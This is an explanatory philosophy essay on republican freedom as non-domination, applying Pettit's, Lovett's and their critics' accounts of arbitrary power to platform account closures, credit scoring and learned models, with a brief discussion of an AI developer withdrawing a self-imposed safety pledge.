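# Freedom as non-domination and the arbitrary power of AI systems over persons

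## What freedom as non-domination means

Freedom as non-domination is a conception of political liberty on which a person is free only if nobody has the power to interfere in her choices at will. It differs from the more familiar idea that freedom is being left alone, because someone with such power may leave her alone for years, and she is still unfree. The conception goes back to the Roman republic, where the standard contrast was between the *liber*, or free citizen, and the slave, who lived under a *dominus*, or master. The historian Quentin Skinner and the philosopher Philip Pettit revived it from the 1980s onwards, and their followers are called neo-republicans, a name unconnected to any present-day party. Philosophers have since applied the idea to software that sorts, steers and judges people, for instance in the book chapter *Freedom, Agency, and Information Technology*.

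### From open doors to doorkeepers

The narrowest account of freedom is Thomas Hobbes's, from the seventeenth century. As Pettit (2024) reconstructs it in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, an obstacle makes someone unfree only if it prevents her from doing what she wants to do. A fine doesn't make her unfree, because she can still go ahead and pay, and neither does a locked door that she never wished to open. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, defined freedom as the absence of restraint and constraint, and concluded that law itself takes freedom away. In the Persuasion interview *Philip Pettit on What It Means to Be Free*, Pettit traces the modern liberal view to Bentham. Isaiah Berlin gave that view its best-known form in his 1958 lecture "Two Concepts of Liberty". He called it negative liberty, meaning that people are free to the extent that others do not interfere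 with their choices.

Berlin's version improves on Hobbes's. If only obstacles to a person's preferred option count, a prisoner can free himself by coming to like prison. Berlin found that absurd and held that every door must be open, including those the person doesn't want to go through. Pettit accepts this but adds a doorkeeper who can shut any of the doors at his own discretion. The person can go through whichever door she likes, but only as long as the doorkeeper is willing. Republican freedom requires that the doors be open and that no one have the power to shut them at will.

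### Interference

Suppose someone can cycle to work, walk or take the bus. Pettit's *Domination and Subordination* (2026) lists four ways in which another agent can interfere with such a choice: removing an option, replacing it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do one of these things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) illustrates the first three with bicycles. A neighbour removes the option of cycling if he runs over the bicycle. If he slashes a tyre, he replaces that option with a worse one, riding after a repair. He misrepresents it if he convinces a credulous cyclist that only idiots ride. He makes a threat when he tells her, believably, that he will slash a tyre if she rides tomorrow.

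Attaching a penalty to an option X replaces it with a different option, which Pettit calls X-minus, provided that the person cares about the penalty. A reward that she can turn down leaves X in place and adds another option, X-plus. A reward that she cannot refuse also replaces X, however welcome it may be.

This list is broad, and some philosophers reject it. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer count only removal as interference. Philippe Van Parijs instead drops the requirement that the interfering agent act knowingly, which matters when a company leaves the act to software.

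### Domination

Domination is a standing relation between agents, whereas interference is an act. In *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, Gädeke (2019) quotes Pettit's 1997 definition of domination, which she calls seminal. One party dominates another to the extent that (1) it can interfere, (2) it can do so "on an arbitrary basis", and (3) the interference would affect particular choices otherwise open to the other party.

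The first part concerns what an agent can do. Pettit gives the example of an employer who could fire a worker for speaking for or against the government, but who lets her speak as she wishes at election time. Although he does not interfere, she speaks with his permission, so in Pettit's terms she has latitude but not liberty. The employer must have some awareness that he has the means to interfere, because without it he cannot use them and does not yet have the power.

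Power is arbitrary when the people subject to it do not effectively control it, although some republicans hold that reliable public rules would be enough control. The word does not mean random or unjust. A slave who has studied his master for twenty years may predict him perfectly, but the master's power is no less arbitrary. Later texts prefer the plainer "uncontrolled".

The third part limits the definition to important choices. A neighbour who can decide at whim where his guest sits at dinner has uncontrolled power over a choice, but that choice is too minor to need a political theory. Republicans want to protect the basic liberties, the choices important enough in a society that everyone should be equally secure in making them. Pettit's examples include speech, association, movement, access to material resources and changing one's employment. For Pettit, everyone must be able to exercise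 these choices at the same time, which rules out a liberty to drive on whichever side of the road one likes. The choices must also keep their appeal when many people exercise them at once, which rules out a liberty to address an assembled audience whenever one feels like it. Law and custom have to define the liberties, and the result varies with culture and technology, so a Roman list would seem odd today.

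Pettit does not require that people be completely protected from everyone in these choices, since nobody can be. Under his eyeball test, people are secure enough when they can look one another in the eye without good reason, based on anyone's power of interference, for fear or deference. The word "good" makes the test largely independent of temperament. A timid person who cringes before a harmless neighbour still passes. A worker whose boss could ruin her fails even if she is defiant, because she has good reason for fear whether or not she feels it. Some powers give no such reason, either because the penalties are trivial or because social disapproval visibly keeps the powerful in check. The test leaves a good deal to judgement about what counts as a good reason, which is a real drawback if a regulator or a court has to apply it.

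Pettit connects the test with relational egalitarianism, the view that equality is mainly about people standing as equals and only secondarily about shares of goods. He credits Elizabeth Anderson and Samuel Scheffler with championing it. On his version, a citizen who travels by private plane and one who travels by bus can both be free persons, as long as neither is at the other's mercy. Pettit still expects that passing the eyeball test would take substantial redistribution, because people without savings or insurance have to accept terms that put them in someone's power.

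### The benevolent master

Republicans rest most of their case against non-interference on one example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* sets out at length. As an argument, it runs like this:

1. A master has the legal right to treat his slaves as he pleases. He happens to be well-meaning, and for the most part he leaves them alone.
2. If freedom is the absence of interference, his slaves enjoy a good measure of freedom, and more of it than the slaves of a brutal master down the road.
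3. But a slave is the standard example of an unfree person.
4. So something other than interference makes these slaves unfree.
5. The slaves of both masters have in common that someone may interfere with them whenever he likes.
6. That power is what makes them unfree, and it would make anyone else unfree who lived under it.

The argument depends mainly on steps 3 and 6. A defender of non-interference can resist step 3 by saying that the gentle master's slaves suffer a grave wrong which is not a loss of freedom, or that they are unfree because interference remains likely (itself the subject of a large dispute). The worry about step 6 is that slavery is wrong in so many ways that the example cannot by itself show that the master's uncontrolled power is the one that matters. Pettit himself quotes Jake Zuehl's remark that the wrongness of slavery is "heavily overdetermined".

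A slave who learns his master's moods and keeps on his good side may suffer less interference every year. On the non-interference view, his freedom is growing. That is hard to accept, and it should be especially hard for followers of Berlin. Berlin denied that a prisoner could become free by adjusting his wishes, and it is not clear why a slave could then become free by charming his master. The non-interference view also implies that colonists become less free if they overthrow an empire that mostly left them alone and elect a government that passes more laws. Joseph Priestley, writing in 1769 about Britain's American colonies, thought that light government changed nothing, because a power that could compel the colonists to pay one penny could compel them to pay their last.

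| Case | Freedom as non-interference | Freedom as non-domination |
|---|---|---|
| Slave whose gentle master leaves him alone | Largely free | Unfree |
| Slave who learns to keep his master sweet | Increasingly free | As unfree as before |
| Colony that an empire hardly troubles | Largely free | Unfree |
| The same colony, independent, with a busier government of its own | Less free than before | Freer than before |
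| Community under minute rules, all of them properly controlled | Hardly free | Free |

The last row counts against the republicans. Few people would choose to live in that community, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes this as a sign that non-interference has some value of its own. Republicans can grant that. Pettit at first treated controlled interference as limiting the use people can make of their freedom without taking it away, and others value both non-interference and non-domination. So the argument, if it works, shows that being left alone is not enough for freedom, but not that it is worthless.

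The two views also recommend different remedies. Someone who cares only about interference has reason to welcome a kinder master, whereas a republican wants to reduce the master's power, through laws that limit it or changes that make the people under him less dependent. Pettit's modern parallels are a husband whose law or culture gives him powers that his wife lacks, and an employer who can fire at will. The chapter on information technology adds a woman who may vote only with her husband's permission, which he gives. Nobody stops her from voting, but she lacks Pettit's "robust" absence of interference, which would continue even if her husband's mood changed.

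### A driver and her account

A driver earns her living through a ride-hailing platform. The company's software can close her account at any time without explanation, though it never has. She chooses her hours, nobody has warned or fined her, and she is paid every week. She is free in the sense that nobody interferes with her, but she is still dominated, like the worker whose boss lets her speak at election time.

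The company's power to close her account affects several of her options. Closure would remove the option of working tomorrow, along with most of her income. The company could also make closure the penalty for turning down a badly paid trip, which would replace the option "refuse" with "refuse and lose the account". It could do the same if she criticises the company in a newspaper or joins a drivers' association, so its power extends to speech and association, which are standard basic liberties. The company can also misrepresent her options, since it controls what her screen shows about fares and demand, though that power does not come from the closure button. Other choices are mostly out of its reach. For example, the company does not learn how she votes in a secret ballot, so it cannot attach a penalty to her vote.

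How much this matters depends on what she would lose by leaving or having to leave. For someone who drives two evenings a month, closure is an annoyance. For someone with a car loan and no other platform in town, it is close to dismissal. Pettit's point in the Persuasion interview about American employers who can fire at will applies fairly directly to her, since finding new work is costly and a dismissal leaves a bad mark on a worker's record. His interviewer, Yascha Mounk, raised the case of people who fear losing a bank account or the income from an online account. Mounk argued that although such losses may be rare, the fear of them still makes people hold back. Pettit agreed that people need protection here.

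The company holds the power. Pettit counts corporate bodies as agents that can dominate, and this one knows what its software can do. Particular managers and engineers exercise parts of that power, such as when they decide what triggers a closure or restore an account. The driver's case does not depend on whether a sufficiently capable system could itself be a dominator, or on harsh treatment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes warehouse and delivery workers whose automated supervisors cut their hours or dismiss them, with no way to contest the outcome. Those workers suffer interference, which can count against their freedom under both theories. The driver's position while her account stays open is objectionable only under the republican theory.

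### How a learned model produces a decision

Software of this kind often contains a learned model, a formula whose numerical weights come from past data instead of a programmer's judgement. To catch fraud, for example, the company collects records of old accounts, describes each account in numbers, and labels it according to whether staff later judged it fraudulent. A training program starts with more or less random weights. It scores every old account, compares the scores with the labels, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating these steps until the error stops falling. The weights then stay fixed, and the formula can score accounts that were not in the records.

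A very small model, with invented figures, might look like this:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = -5 + 10c + 0.8m$$

Here $c$ is the share of trips that a driver cancelled last month and $m$ is the number of times her phone's location failed to match the route. The score always falls between 0 and 1, and the company reads it as an estimated probability of fraud. A driver who cancelled a tenth of her trips and had one mismatch gets $z = -3.2$ and a score of about 0.04. If she then starts working among tall buildings, where satellite positioning drifts, and has eight mismatches, her $z$ rises to 2.4 and her score to about 0.92, though she is driving exactly as before.

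The score has no effect until someone attaches a consequence to it. The driver loses her account if the company closes accounts above 0.90, but if the cut-off is 0.95 she keeps it and never hears about the score. Real models may have millions of weights or more, and none of them need have a meaning that a person could state, so the staff may be unable to give her a reason even if they want to. But people at the company chose the records, the labels, the cut-off and the consequence, and they can close an account by hand whatever the score. If they lowered the cut-off from 0.95 to 0.90 tonight, the driver would have no say, and she would probably find out when she tried to log in.

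## When algorithmic power is arbitrary

The ride-hailing company can lower its cut-off tonight, and no driver can stop it. Most republicans would call that power arbitrary, but they disagree about what would make it non-arbitrary. On Pettit's early account, something would have to force the company to serve the drivers' interests. Frank Lovett, another leading republican, thinks effective public rules would be enough. On Pettit's later account, the drivers would need some control over the company's decisions. These can be called the interest, rule and control accounts.

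### Interests, rules and control

In his 1997 book *Republicanism*, Pettit called interference arbitrary when it is "not forced to track" the interests of the people affected, as they themselves judge those interests. In *The Determinacy of Republican Policy*, Pettit (2006) explains that the word "forced" rules out tracking interests by luck. A lender that treats applicants well only because it happens to be profitable this year doesn't meet this condition. The interests that count are those people are ready to avow, whether or not they ought to avow them. Pettit's model is Ulysses's crew, who kept him tied to the mast despite his protests but were bound by what he had told them he wanted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on domination points out that relying on what people actually value makes it hard to explain what is wrong with the position of brainwashed slaves who value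 their subordination.

Lovett, in *What counts as arbitrary power?*, defends a procedural view instead. Power stops being arbitrary when effective rules, procedures or goals reliably constrain it and everyone concerned knows what they are. "Reliably" means the constraints would hold through a wide range of changed circumstances. Lovett imagines a powerful group that does as it likes with everyone else. The weaker groups can't challenge its position, so they ask only that someone write its privileges down and that independent judges enforce them impartially. The powerful group agrees, since the rules will favour it anyway. Lovett thinks the weaker groups are now less dominated, even though the rules don't express their will. He accepts that even Jim Crow or apartheid might have ceased to be dominating if officials had kept strictly to explicit rules, though both would have remained oppressive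 for other reasons.

Arnold and Harris (2017), in *What is arbitrary power?*, press the objection with the example of a rule that tells a school to expel minority students. Lovett can reply that domination isn't the only evil and that such a rule is unfair on other grounds. But most republicans treat non-domination as the core of justice, so saying that a rule removes domination is high praise, which Arnold and Harris don't think this rule deserves. Blunt (2015), in *On the Source, Site, and Modes of Domination*, proposes testing any account of domination against slavery, the standard case. The rule account looks weak by that test too, because judges could apply a slave code scrupulously and the people under it would still be enslaved.

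Still, Lovett is right that rules can help people who had no part in writing them. The encyclopedia entry describes a law that lets one man put another in the stocks but not whip him. The stronger man no longer settles everything by his own judgment, so his power is less "deliberatively isolated", in Christopher McCammon's phrase. But a whole group can write such laws while consulting only its own members, as happened under Jim Crow. A code of conduct that lenders draw up among themselves has the same defect.

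Pettit's later account uses a more everyday example. Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only at twenty-four hours' notice, however much she pleads. When he refuses to return it at midnight, he interferes with her choice, but on her terms. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, argues that if Bob instead makes her wait because she irritates him, or because he has decided that waiting is good for her, he dominates her, even though she waits just as long.

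To control a process in this sense, a person must have some influence over it and use that influence to push it in a direction she wants. Dzoba, in *Guarding Against Imperium*, takes this two-part account from Pettit's 2012 book *On the People's Terms*. Someone whose complaint makes a lender change its formula at random has had influence but no control. The account is hard to apply to large groups, because one citizen among millions can't literally control a state or a credit bureau. Requiring only that she have a fair share of control would bring fairness, a moral notion, into the definition of domination, and Pettit wanted to define domination without one.

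### Why Pettit changed his wording

People often contrast "arbitrary" with "reasonable", which led some of Pettit's critics to think he had tacitly built a theory of justice into his definition of freedom. Christopher McMahon took arbitrary interference to mean interference without a proper moral licence. He argued that, where reasonable people disagree, whatever a suitable government procedure permits will then count as non-arbitrary, and republicans will have no ground for criticising it. Pettit replied that McMahon had reversed the order of explanation, because a suitable procedure licenses a tax only when the tax is already under the citizens' control. Whether it is under their control is a question of fact, so people with different values should be able to agree on the answer and then argue about how bad the domination is.

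Ian Carter similarly objected that if a government can physically stop someone from doing something and still leave her free because the government serves the common interest, then her freedom depends on a view about what governments are for. According to Dzoba, Pettit responded from 2008 onwards with the idea of counter-control, which holds that another agent's power leaves a person free to the extent that she can in fact check it. The word "uncontrolled" conveys this factual meaning more clearly than "arbitrary" did.

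In his 2026 paper, Pettit distinguishes an arbitrary power of interference from a power of arbitrary interference. In the first phrase "arbitrary" describes the power and means unchecked, while in the second it describes the acts and presumably means unjustified. A lender who may turn away anyone he pleases has an arbitrary power of interference, however sensible each refusal is. A clerk who makes a foolish decision has interfered arbitrarily in the everyday sense, but his power is checked if a tribunal will reverse the decision on request.

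Scholars disagree about whether Pettit changed his view or only his vocabulary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on republicanism treats the new word as only a gain in clarity. Arnold and Harris treat the interest account and the control account as rival theories, reject the control account, and conclude that Pettit "got it right the first time". In his 2006 reply to McMahon, Pettit treats the two as one, saying that people control interference in the sense that the interferer is forced to track their interests. This works as long as the people affected do the forcing, but if somebody else does it, the interferer tracks their interests without being under their control.

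### One credit score, three verdicts

Consider a credit bureau that scores loan applicants with a simple formula (the figures are invented):

$$\text{score} = 600 + 10y - 40m - 15q$$

Here $y$ is the number of years at the applicant's current address, $m$ is the number of payments she missed in the last two years, and $q$ is the number of times she applied for credit in the last six months. Every lender in her region uses the score and turns away anyone below 600, so a low score takes away the option of borrowing. The bureau's software applies the formula to everyone in the same way. The applicants can't see the formula, and the owner can rewrite it overnight.

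An applicant with six years at her address, one missed payment and one recent application scores 605 and gets her loan. That night the scoring system's owner raises the penalty for recent applications from 15 points to 25. An applicant with the same record scores 595 the next morning, and every lender rejects her.

The owner's power is arbitrary on all three accounts. Nothing forces him to track the applicants' interests. The formula binds his staff, so a clerk can't add ten points for a friend, but no rule binds him. And the applicants have no influence over him. The three accounts lead to different verdicts only when the arrangement changes.

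| Arrangement | Interest account | Rule account | Control account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret formula, owner can rewrite it overnight | Arbitrary | Arbitrary | Arbitrary |
| Published formula, owner can still rewrite it overnight | Arbitrary | Arbitrary | Arbitrary |
| Published formula that favours lenders; courts enforce it, and any change needs a fixed public procedure | Arbitrary | Not arbitrary | Arbitrary |
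| A regulator beyond the applicants' influence forces the owner to serve them, working entirely in secret | Not arbitrary | Arbitrary | Arbitrary |
| Borrowers elect a board, which sets a public formula that suits most of them and harms a minority | Arbitrary towards the minority | Not arbitrary | Not arbitrary, if an equal vote is control enough |

The enforced formula that favours lenders is a banking version of Lovett's case of written-down privileges. Applicants do benefit from it, because they can plan and the owner can't surprise them. But if the lenders wrote the formula to suit themselves, it seems odd to say that applicants are no longer in anyone's power.

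Arnold and Harris disagree with the later Pettit about the secret regulator. They discuss a similar case, a person who could live under Swedish laws in which she has no say. As long as those laws protect her interests, they argue, she doesn't depend on the generosity of Swedish politicians. The argument holds if the protection is effective and will last. But something has to keep the regulator protecting people after a change of government or lobbying by the owner, and the most obvious candidate is some power held by the people themselves. So the interest account may be right about what domination is, even though it may be hard in practice to protect people's interests without giving them some control.

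The elected board is a difficult case for the control account because the outvoted borrowers have the same influence as everyone else but still can't get a loan. Arnold and Harris object that if having a vote is enough to escape domination, the theory doesn't rule out a majority voting for policies that dominate.

Private lenders also raise a problem for the interest account. Pettit says a government must track the common interests of its citizens, whereas a private party must track the interests of the person it interferes with. An applicant's most obvious interest is in getting the loan. If that interest is what counts, every refusal is arbitrary, and no credit bureau could do its job without dominating people. She might also avow an interest in accurate records and in avoiding a debt that would ruin her. Those interests give a more sensible standard, but whether a refusal is arbitrary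 then depends on which of her interests the lender has to consult.

### Unpredictable, opaque, unreasonable, uncontrolled

Complaints about algorithms often run four things together, and the credit score helps to pull them apart.

A decision can be unpredictable without coming from uncontrolled power. If a credit union has money for ten loans and forty qualified members, the members may vote to draw lots. None of them can predict the result, but the draw doesn't put them at anyone's mercy. Conversely, anyone who has the bureau's formula can predict its results exactly, but this does nothing to limit the owner's power. Discretion is closer to arbitrariness, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the two as well. The United States Congress gives the Federal Reserve, the country's central bank, wide discretion, and this need not reduce anyone's freedom as long as the bank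 is answerable to a shared understanding of its goals and permitted means.

Power can be arbitrary even when its holder has good reasons for a decision. The owner may have raised the penalty because his data showed that people who had recently applied elsewhere defaulted more often. That would be a respectable reason, but the applicants would be just as powerless as if he had acted on a whim. If the members of the credit union adopted a silly rule, they would be making a mistake, but they could undo it.

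A decision is opaque when people can't find out how it is made, either because the owner keeps the formula secret or because nobody can say what the weights mean, as with a large learned model. People can still control an opaque system. The credit union's members, for example, might agree to keep their fraud checks secret so that fraudsters can't dodge them, and elect auditors who may read and overrule the checks. Most members would never see the checks, but they would have set the terms of the secrecy and could end it.

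Publishing a model's logic does not by itself end domination, because people can know the logic in full and still have no control over it. Suppose the bureau publishes its formula. The applicant learns that each recent application lowers her score, so she stops comparing lenders and her score goes up. She is better off, but she has arranged her behaviour to suit the owner, rather like a slave who studies his master's moods. The owner can change the penalty again next week, and she has no say in that decision.

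Secrecy nevertheless makes control much harder. A woman whose application fails can't tell whether the bureau recorded a payment wrongly, changed a weight or moved the cut-off, so she doesn't know what to ask for. Two people who lost points for the same bad reason can't discover that they have a common complaint. Even if they protest and the owner changes something, they can't check that he changed it in the direction they wanted, and to have control they must be able to direct changes as well as prompt them. Any procedure for challenging a decision therefore needs some disclosure, to the applicant or to someone acting for her.

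### Limits that the powerful set for themselves

Suppose the bureau's owner sincerely promises never to change the formula without ninety days' notice, and keeps his word for years. In the 2012 book, which Simpson quotes, Pettit holds that such a promise can't contain domination on its own, because even someone who believes that interfering is wrong may do it out of weakness or malice. Pettit requires external checks that remove or replace the option of interfering or put it "cognitively off the menu". The only internal check he accepts is a disabling one, such as a phobia, and an ordinary promise doesn't make the owner unable to interfere.

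Simpson thinks this requirement is too strict for anyone to meet. He describes a Dalit, a member of India's lowest caste group, who draws water from a well that the upper castes also use. The other villagers have sincerely given up caste prejudice, but only their own convictions prevent them from joining together to attack him. If only external checks count, he remains dominated, and so is everyone who lives among people able to gang up on them. Simpson concludes that freedom has to rest partly on civic virtue. If he is right, nobody can dismiss a company's commitment merely because it is internal. But several villagers would have to turn against him at once, whereas a company can abandon its policy with a single decision.

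Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made a decision of this kind in February 2026, when it dropped a pledge from its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety rules that it wrote for itself. The company had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. There is a serious argument for this condition, since a careful company that pauses alone may only let a careless one take the lead.

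The case is about how well the pledge worked as a check, not about who dominates whom, because developing a model doesn't in itself interfere with anyone's choices. Whether the company had good reasons is a separate question from whether anyone could have held it to the pledge. On the control account, the pledge was a weak check at best, because the company could withdraw it without the agreement of the people it was meant to protect. The pledge was public, but it does little better on the rule account, because Lovett requires constraints that hold when circumstances change, and a stronger competitor is a foreseeable change.

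Public promises do count for something. The eyeball test allows for social disapproval that keeps the powerful in check, and Pettit, in his 2006 reply to McMahon, treats domination as a matter of degree that depends on the difficulties and losses that interfering would bring. A company that breaks a public promise may lose customers, staff and goodwill. Those losses are an external check because other people impose them, and the strength of the check depends on how much the company minds them.

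The bureau's owner could go further and give someone else the power to hold him to his ninety days' notice. He could write the notice period into a contract that applicants can enforce, or accept a licence under which a regulator must approve each change. He would still have chosen the limit, but he could no longer remove it just by changing his mind.

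## Whether unexercised power matters if interference is unlikely

A company that keeps a promise for years makes interference less likely, even if nobody could have forced it to keep its word. Some philosophers think people are unfree only in proportion to the probability that someone will actually interfere with them. Laborde (2024), in *Being Free, Feeling Free*, lists Ian Carter, Matthew Kramer, and Robert Goodin and Frank Jackson among them. If they are right, republicans have mistaken a common cause of unfreedom for unfreedom itself, and non-domination adds nothing to a careful account of non-interference.

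### Two platforms

Two hypothetical ride-hailing platforms have 100,000 drivers each. Platform A can close any account at will, and it closes 100 a year, or 1 in 1,000. Platform B can close an account only for cause and after a hearing, and it closes 1,000 a year, or 1 in 100. If freedom depends only on the likelihood of closure, A's drivers are freer. A republican would say B's drivers are freer, because only A can remove a driver whenever it likes.

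Carter and Kramer don't have to accept the simple ranking, because they don't measure freedom by the overall rate of interference. In *Social Power and Negative Freedom*, Carter (2007) counts the combinations of actions open to a person. A robber who says "your money or your life" leaves his victim free to keep the money and free to walk away, but not free to do both. For each combination, Carter considers how likely someone would be to prevent it if the person attempted it. He calls the total the person's "expected preclusion", and the higher it is, the less free the person is.

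Suppose that 100 drivers on each platform criticise it in public during the year. A closes the accounts of 30 of its critics, and B closes the account of one. A's other 70 closures are among the 99,900 drivers who keep quiet, so their risk is about 0.07%.

| What a driver might do | Chance that A prevents it | Chance that B prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| Drive all year and keep quiet | 0.07% | 1% |
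| Criticise the platform and not drive | 0% | 0% |
| Drive all year and criticise the platform | 30% | 1% |
| Expected preclusion (the sum) | 0.3007 | 0.02 |

On this measure A restricts its drivers about fifteen times as much as B does, although it closes a tenth as many accounts. Adding harmless options, such as singing in a choir, doesn't change the ranking, because a driver could combine each one with either criticism or silence. It also doesn't matter that few drivers want to criticise A, because the 30% is the risk any driver would run if she tried. A closes few accounts partly because its drivers stay silent. If 10,000 drivers spoke up and A treated them the same way, it would close more than 3,000 accounts a year.

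The same reasoning gives defenders of non-interference an answer to the charge that, on their view, a slave becomes freer by charming his master. Carter and Shnayderman (2018), in *The Impossibility of “Freedom as Independence”*, reply that the slave can do many things, but only in combination with flattering his master. If he stopped, he would lose most of those options, so he is less free than someone who never had to flatter anyone. They also point out that a kind master's mood may change, or a less kind person may take his place. Likewise, a driver who works for a platform with a tolerant owner should consider the chance that the owner will sell it when judging how free he is.

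### A master who will never interfere

The two sides still disagree about one case. Suppose A's owner can close accounts at will but dislikes doing it so much that even a critic has only a one-in-a-million risk of losing an account, and that this will not change. Carter and Kramer would have to say A's drivers are freer than B's. Republicans would say A's drivers are as unfree as before, because they can still drive only as long as the owner lets them.

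Carter and Shnayderman report the liberal replies that such an owner is highly unrealistic and that, if he did exist, his drivers would have no reason for constant fear and so no reason to call themselves unfree. They also cite Kramer's point that anyone who wants to make oppression unlikely should usually stop people from accumulating the power to oppress. In most real cases, then, both sides would support the same limits on A.

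This answer does have a drawback for liberals. As Goldwater notes in *Freedom and Actual Interference*, Carter and Kramer concede that a slave's exposure to interference is a contingent matter of likelihood. For a republican, the slave is unfree because he is a slave, whatever his master's temperament. Calling the benevolent master unrealistic is also a weak reply, since republicans chose the case to separate the power to interfere from the likelihood of interference, which normally go together. But if they nearly always go together, the disagreement makes little difference to policy, at least among human beings. It would matter more if someone could build a powerful AI system that cannot want to interfere.

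### Simpson's impossibility argument

If the mere possibility of interference makes a person unfree, republicans may have to conclude that everyone is unfree. Simpson imagines a slave with three masters, none of whom could interfere with him without the help of another. One is eager to interfere, but the other two refuse to join in. Simpson thinks these two plainly dominate the slave, because either could bring about the interference by changing her mind. If the eager master becomes kind as well, two people would have to change their minds instead of one. But it would still be prudent for the slave to stay on good terms with all three, and republicans treat that kind of dependence as a mark of domination, so Simpson concludes that the slave is still unfree. Everyone, including kings and generals, lives among people who could gang up on them, so nobody can be free in the republican sense.

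A republican could reply that domination is a relation between two wills only. Simpson takes a test for this from the philosopher Niko Kolodny, under which one person dominates another only if the interference would happen when that person decided on it and everyone else's will stayed fixed. With three kind masters it wouldn't happen, so none of them dominates the slave. But this reply creates a problem for republicans, who rely on citizens to keep their government in check, because no citizen can do that alone. Either people have power over officials merely because they could join together, in which case they have the same power over any unpopular neighbour, or nobody is controlling the officials.

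Carter and Shnayderman add that someone might always seize the state itself and gain power over everyone in it. They object more strongly to Christian List and Laura Valentini, who define freedom as the robust absence of all constraints, arbitrary or not. On that definition, a man called Mark isn't free to take a nap, because his wife could stab him once he falls asleep. Pettit avoids this result because Mark's wife would face punishment, so her power isn't arbitrary. Carter and Shnayderman find that odd too, because a stabbing takes away Mark's freedom whether or not the police arrest anyone.

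### Teams, multitudes and ignorable possibilities

Ingham and Lovett (2019), in *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action*, answer Simpson with game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. They begin with a single powerful person. Let $v$ be how much he values stopping another person's action, and $c$ how much he would lose by intervening. He will intervene if $v > c$. He has the ability to frustrate the other person's choice if his intervention would work and he would go through with it for a high enough $v$.

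A group can easily fail to meet the last condition. Suppose two people can stop a third only if they act together. If both act, each gets $v - c$. Someone who acts alone loses $c$, and if neither acts, both get 0. With $v = 10$ and $c = 1$, each would gain 9 if they acted together. But if each expects the other to do nothing, each expects to lose 1 by acting, so neither acts. Raising $v$ to 1,000 doesn't help as long as their expectations stay the same. If each expects the other to act, however, both will act, and they have a real ability to interfere.

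Ingham and Lovett call a group with this ability a team and a group without it a mere multitude, which they argue dominates nobody. The strangers in a restaurant could block the door to a new customer, but normally none of them would expect the rest to join in. Simpson's Dalit is safe for the same reason if all the villagers believe the others have given up caste prejudice. But he is not free in a village where people generally enforce caste norms, even if the few villagers at the well today happen to be tolerant. Citizens can still control their officials, because elections and a habit of resisting abuses give each citizen reason to expect support from the others.

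This seems a good answer to Simpson about crowds, but it doesn't excuse a platform company. The company already has managers, passwords and a chain of command, so one person can close an account without wondering whether anyone else will help.

Ingham and Lovett still have to deal with individuals who could do terrible things if they wanted to badly enough. A man could hold his flatmate captive if he didn't mind going to prison. They don't want to say that he therefore dominates her, so they treat some possible preferences as ignorable. A preference is ignorable if nothing much would change once it became common knowledge that the powerful person doesn't have it. (Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.) Nobody would behave differently on learning that the man is unwilling to go to prison, because everyone already takes that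 for granted. A slave, by contrast, might stop flattering his master if it became common knowledge that the master would never bother to cross a hot lawn to give the foreman an order.

Platform A's power does not look ignorable. If it became common knowledge that the owner would never punish criticism, more drivers would probably talk to journalists, and more journalists would call them. That could be true even if every driver already thought punishment unlikely. Ingham and Lovett give the example of a gentle husband who has the legal power to forbid his wife to take a job. She is certain he would never use it, but employers don't know this, so they make little effort to recruit her and she has little reason to train. Ingham and Lovett conclude that his power is not ignorable and that the probability of interference does not decide whether he dominates her.

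Jafarov and Huseynli (2022), in *Republican freedom, domination, and ignorability*, reply that this reintroduces probability. The husband is certain not to prevent his wife from working, but the employers are quite likely to. If their behaviour is part of what makes her unfree, it should be included in the calculation from the start, and the probability that someone will frustrate her choice is then high. They seem right about the example. A republican can say that the employers would prevent her only because of the husband's legal power, but Carter can say the same, since he accepts that power can be a cause of unfreedom.

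Their other objection is probably more damaging. They describe a wife who is terminally ill and so depressed that she no longer cares whether she leaves the house. The law lets her husband confine her. Neither she nor anyone else would act differently if they learned that he will never do so. His power is therefore ignorable by definition, but he still has it. Her case resembles that of Berlin's prisoner, who frees himself by coming to like prison. Drivers who no longer even consider criticising their platform might be in a similar position, because an assurance that it tolerates critics would not change what they do.

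Taken literally, Ingham and Lovett's test also implies that a slave is free if it is already common knowledge that his master will never interfere, because making this common knowledge could not change anyone's behaviour. No republican wants to accept this. Ingham and Lovett could reply that real masters' intentions are never common knowledge, but that is close to the liberal reply that such masters are unrealistic.

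### Powers that nobody notices

In 2003 the philosopher Gerald Gaus described a power that has no effect on anyone's behaviour because nobody knows about it. In his example, an ex-Soviet general in Ukraine keeps a battery of nuclear missiles throughout the 1990s and maintains them as a hobby. Gaus grants that he was a little less secure than he thought, but he finds it absurd to say that he was less free, or that his freedom increased when the general gave the missiles up.

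Frank Lovett and Christopher McCammon reply that domination requires a social relationship, in which people have to take one another's actions into account when they decide what to do. On their account, the general dominated nobody because nobody had to take him into account. *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats* argues on republican grounds that people can be at the mercy of someone they have never heard of, and that they would have reason to start acting strategically if they found out about him. On this view, the general did make people unfree, and his case is useful because it shows how weak the existing safeguards were.

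The two answers differ over ordinary software. A payment company may be able to freeze the takings of a shopkeeper who has never read its terms and never thinks about that possibility. If domination requires her to take the company's reactions into account, the company begins to dominate her only when she reads the terms. That is hard to believe, because her reading them gives the company no new power. The answer without this requirement seems better here, although it means accepting that people are unfree in many ways they never notice.

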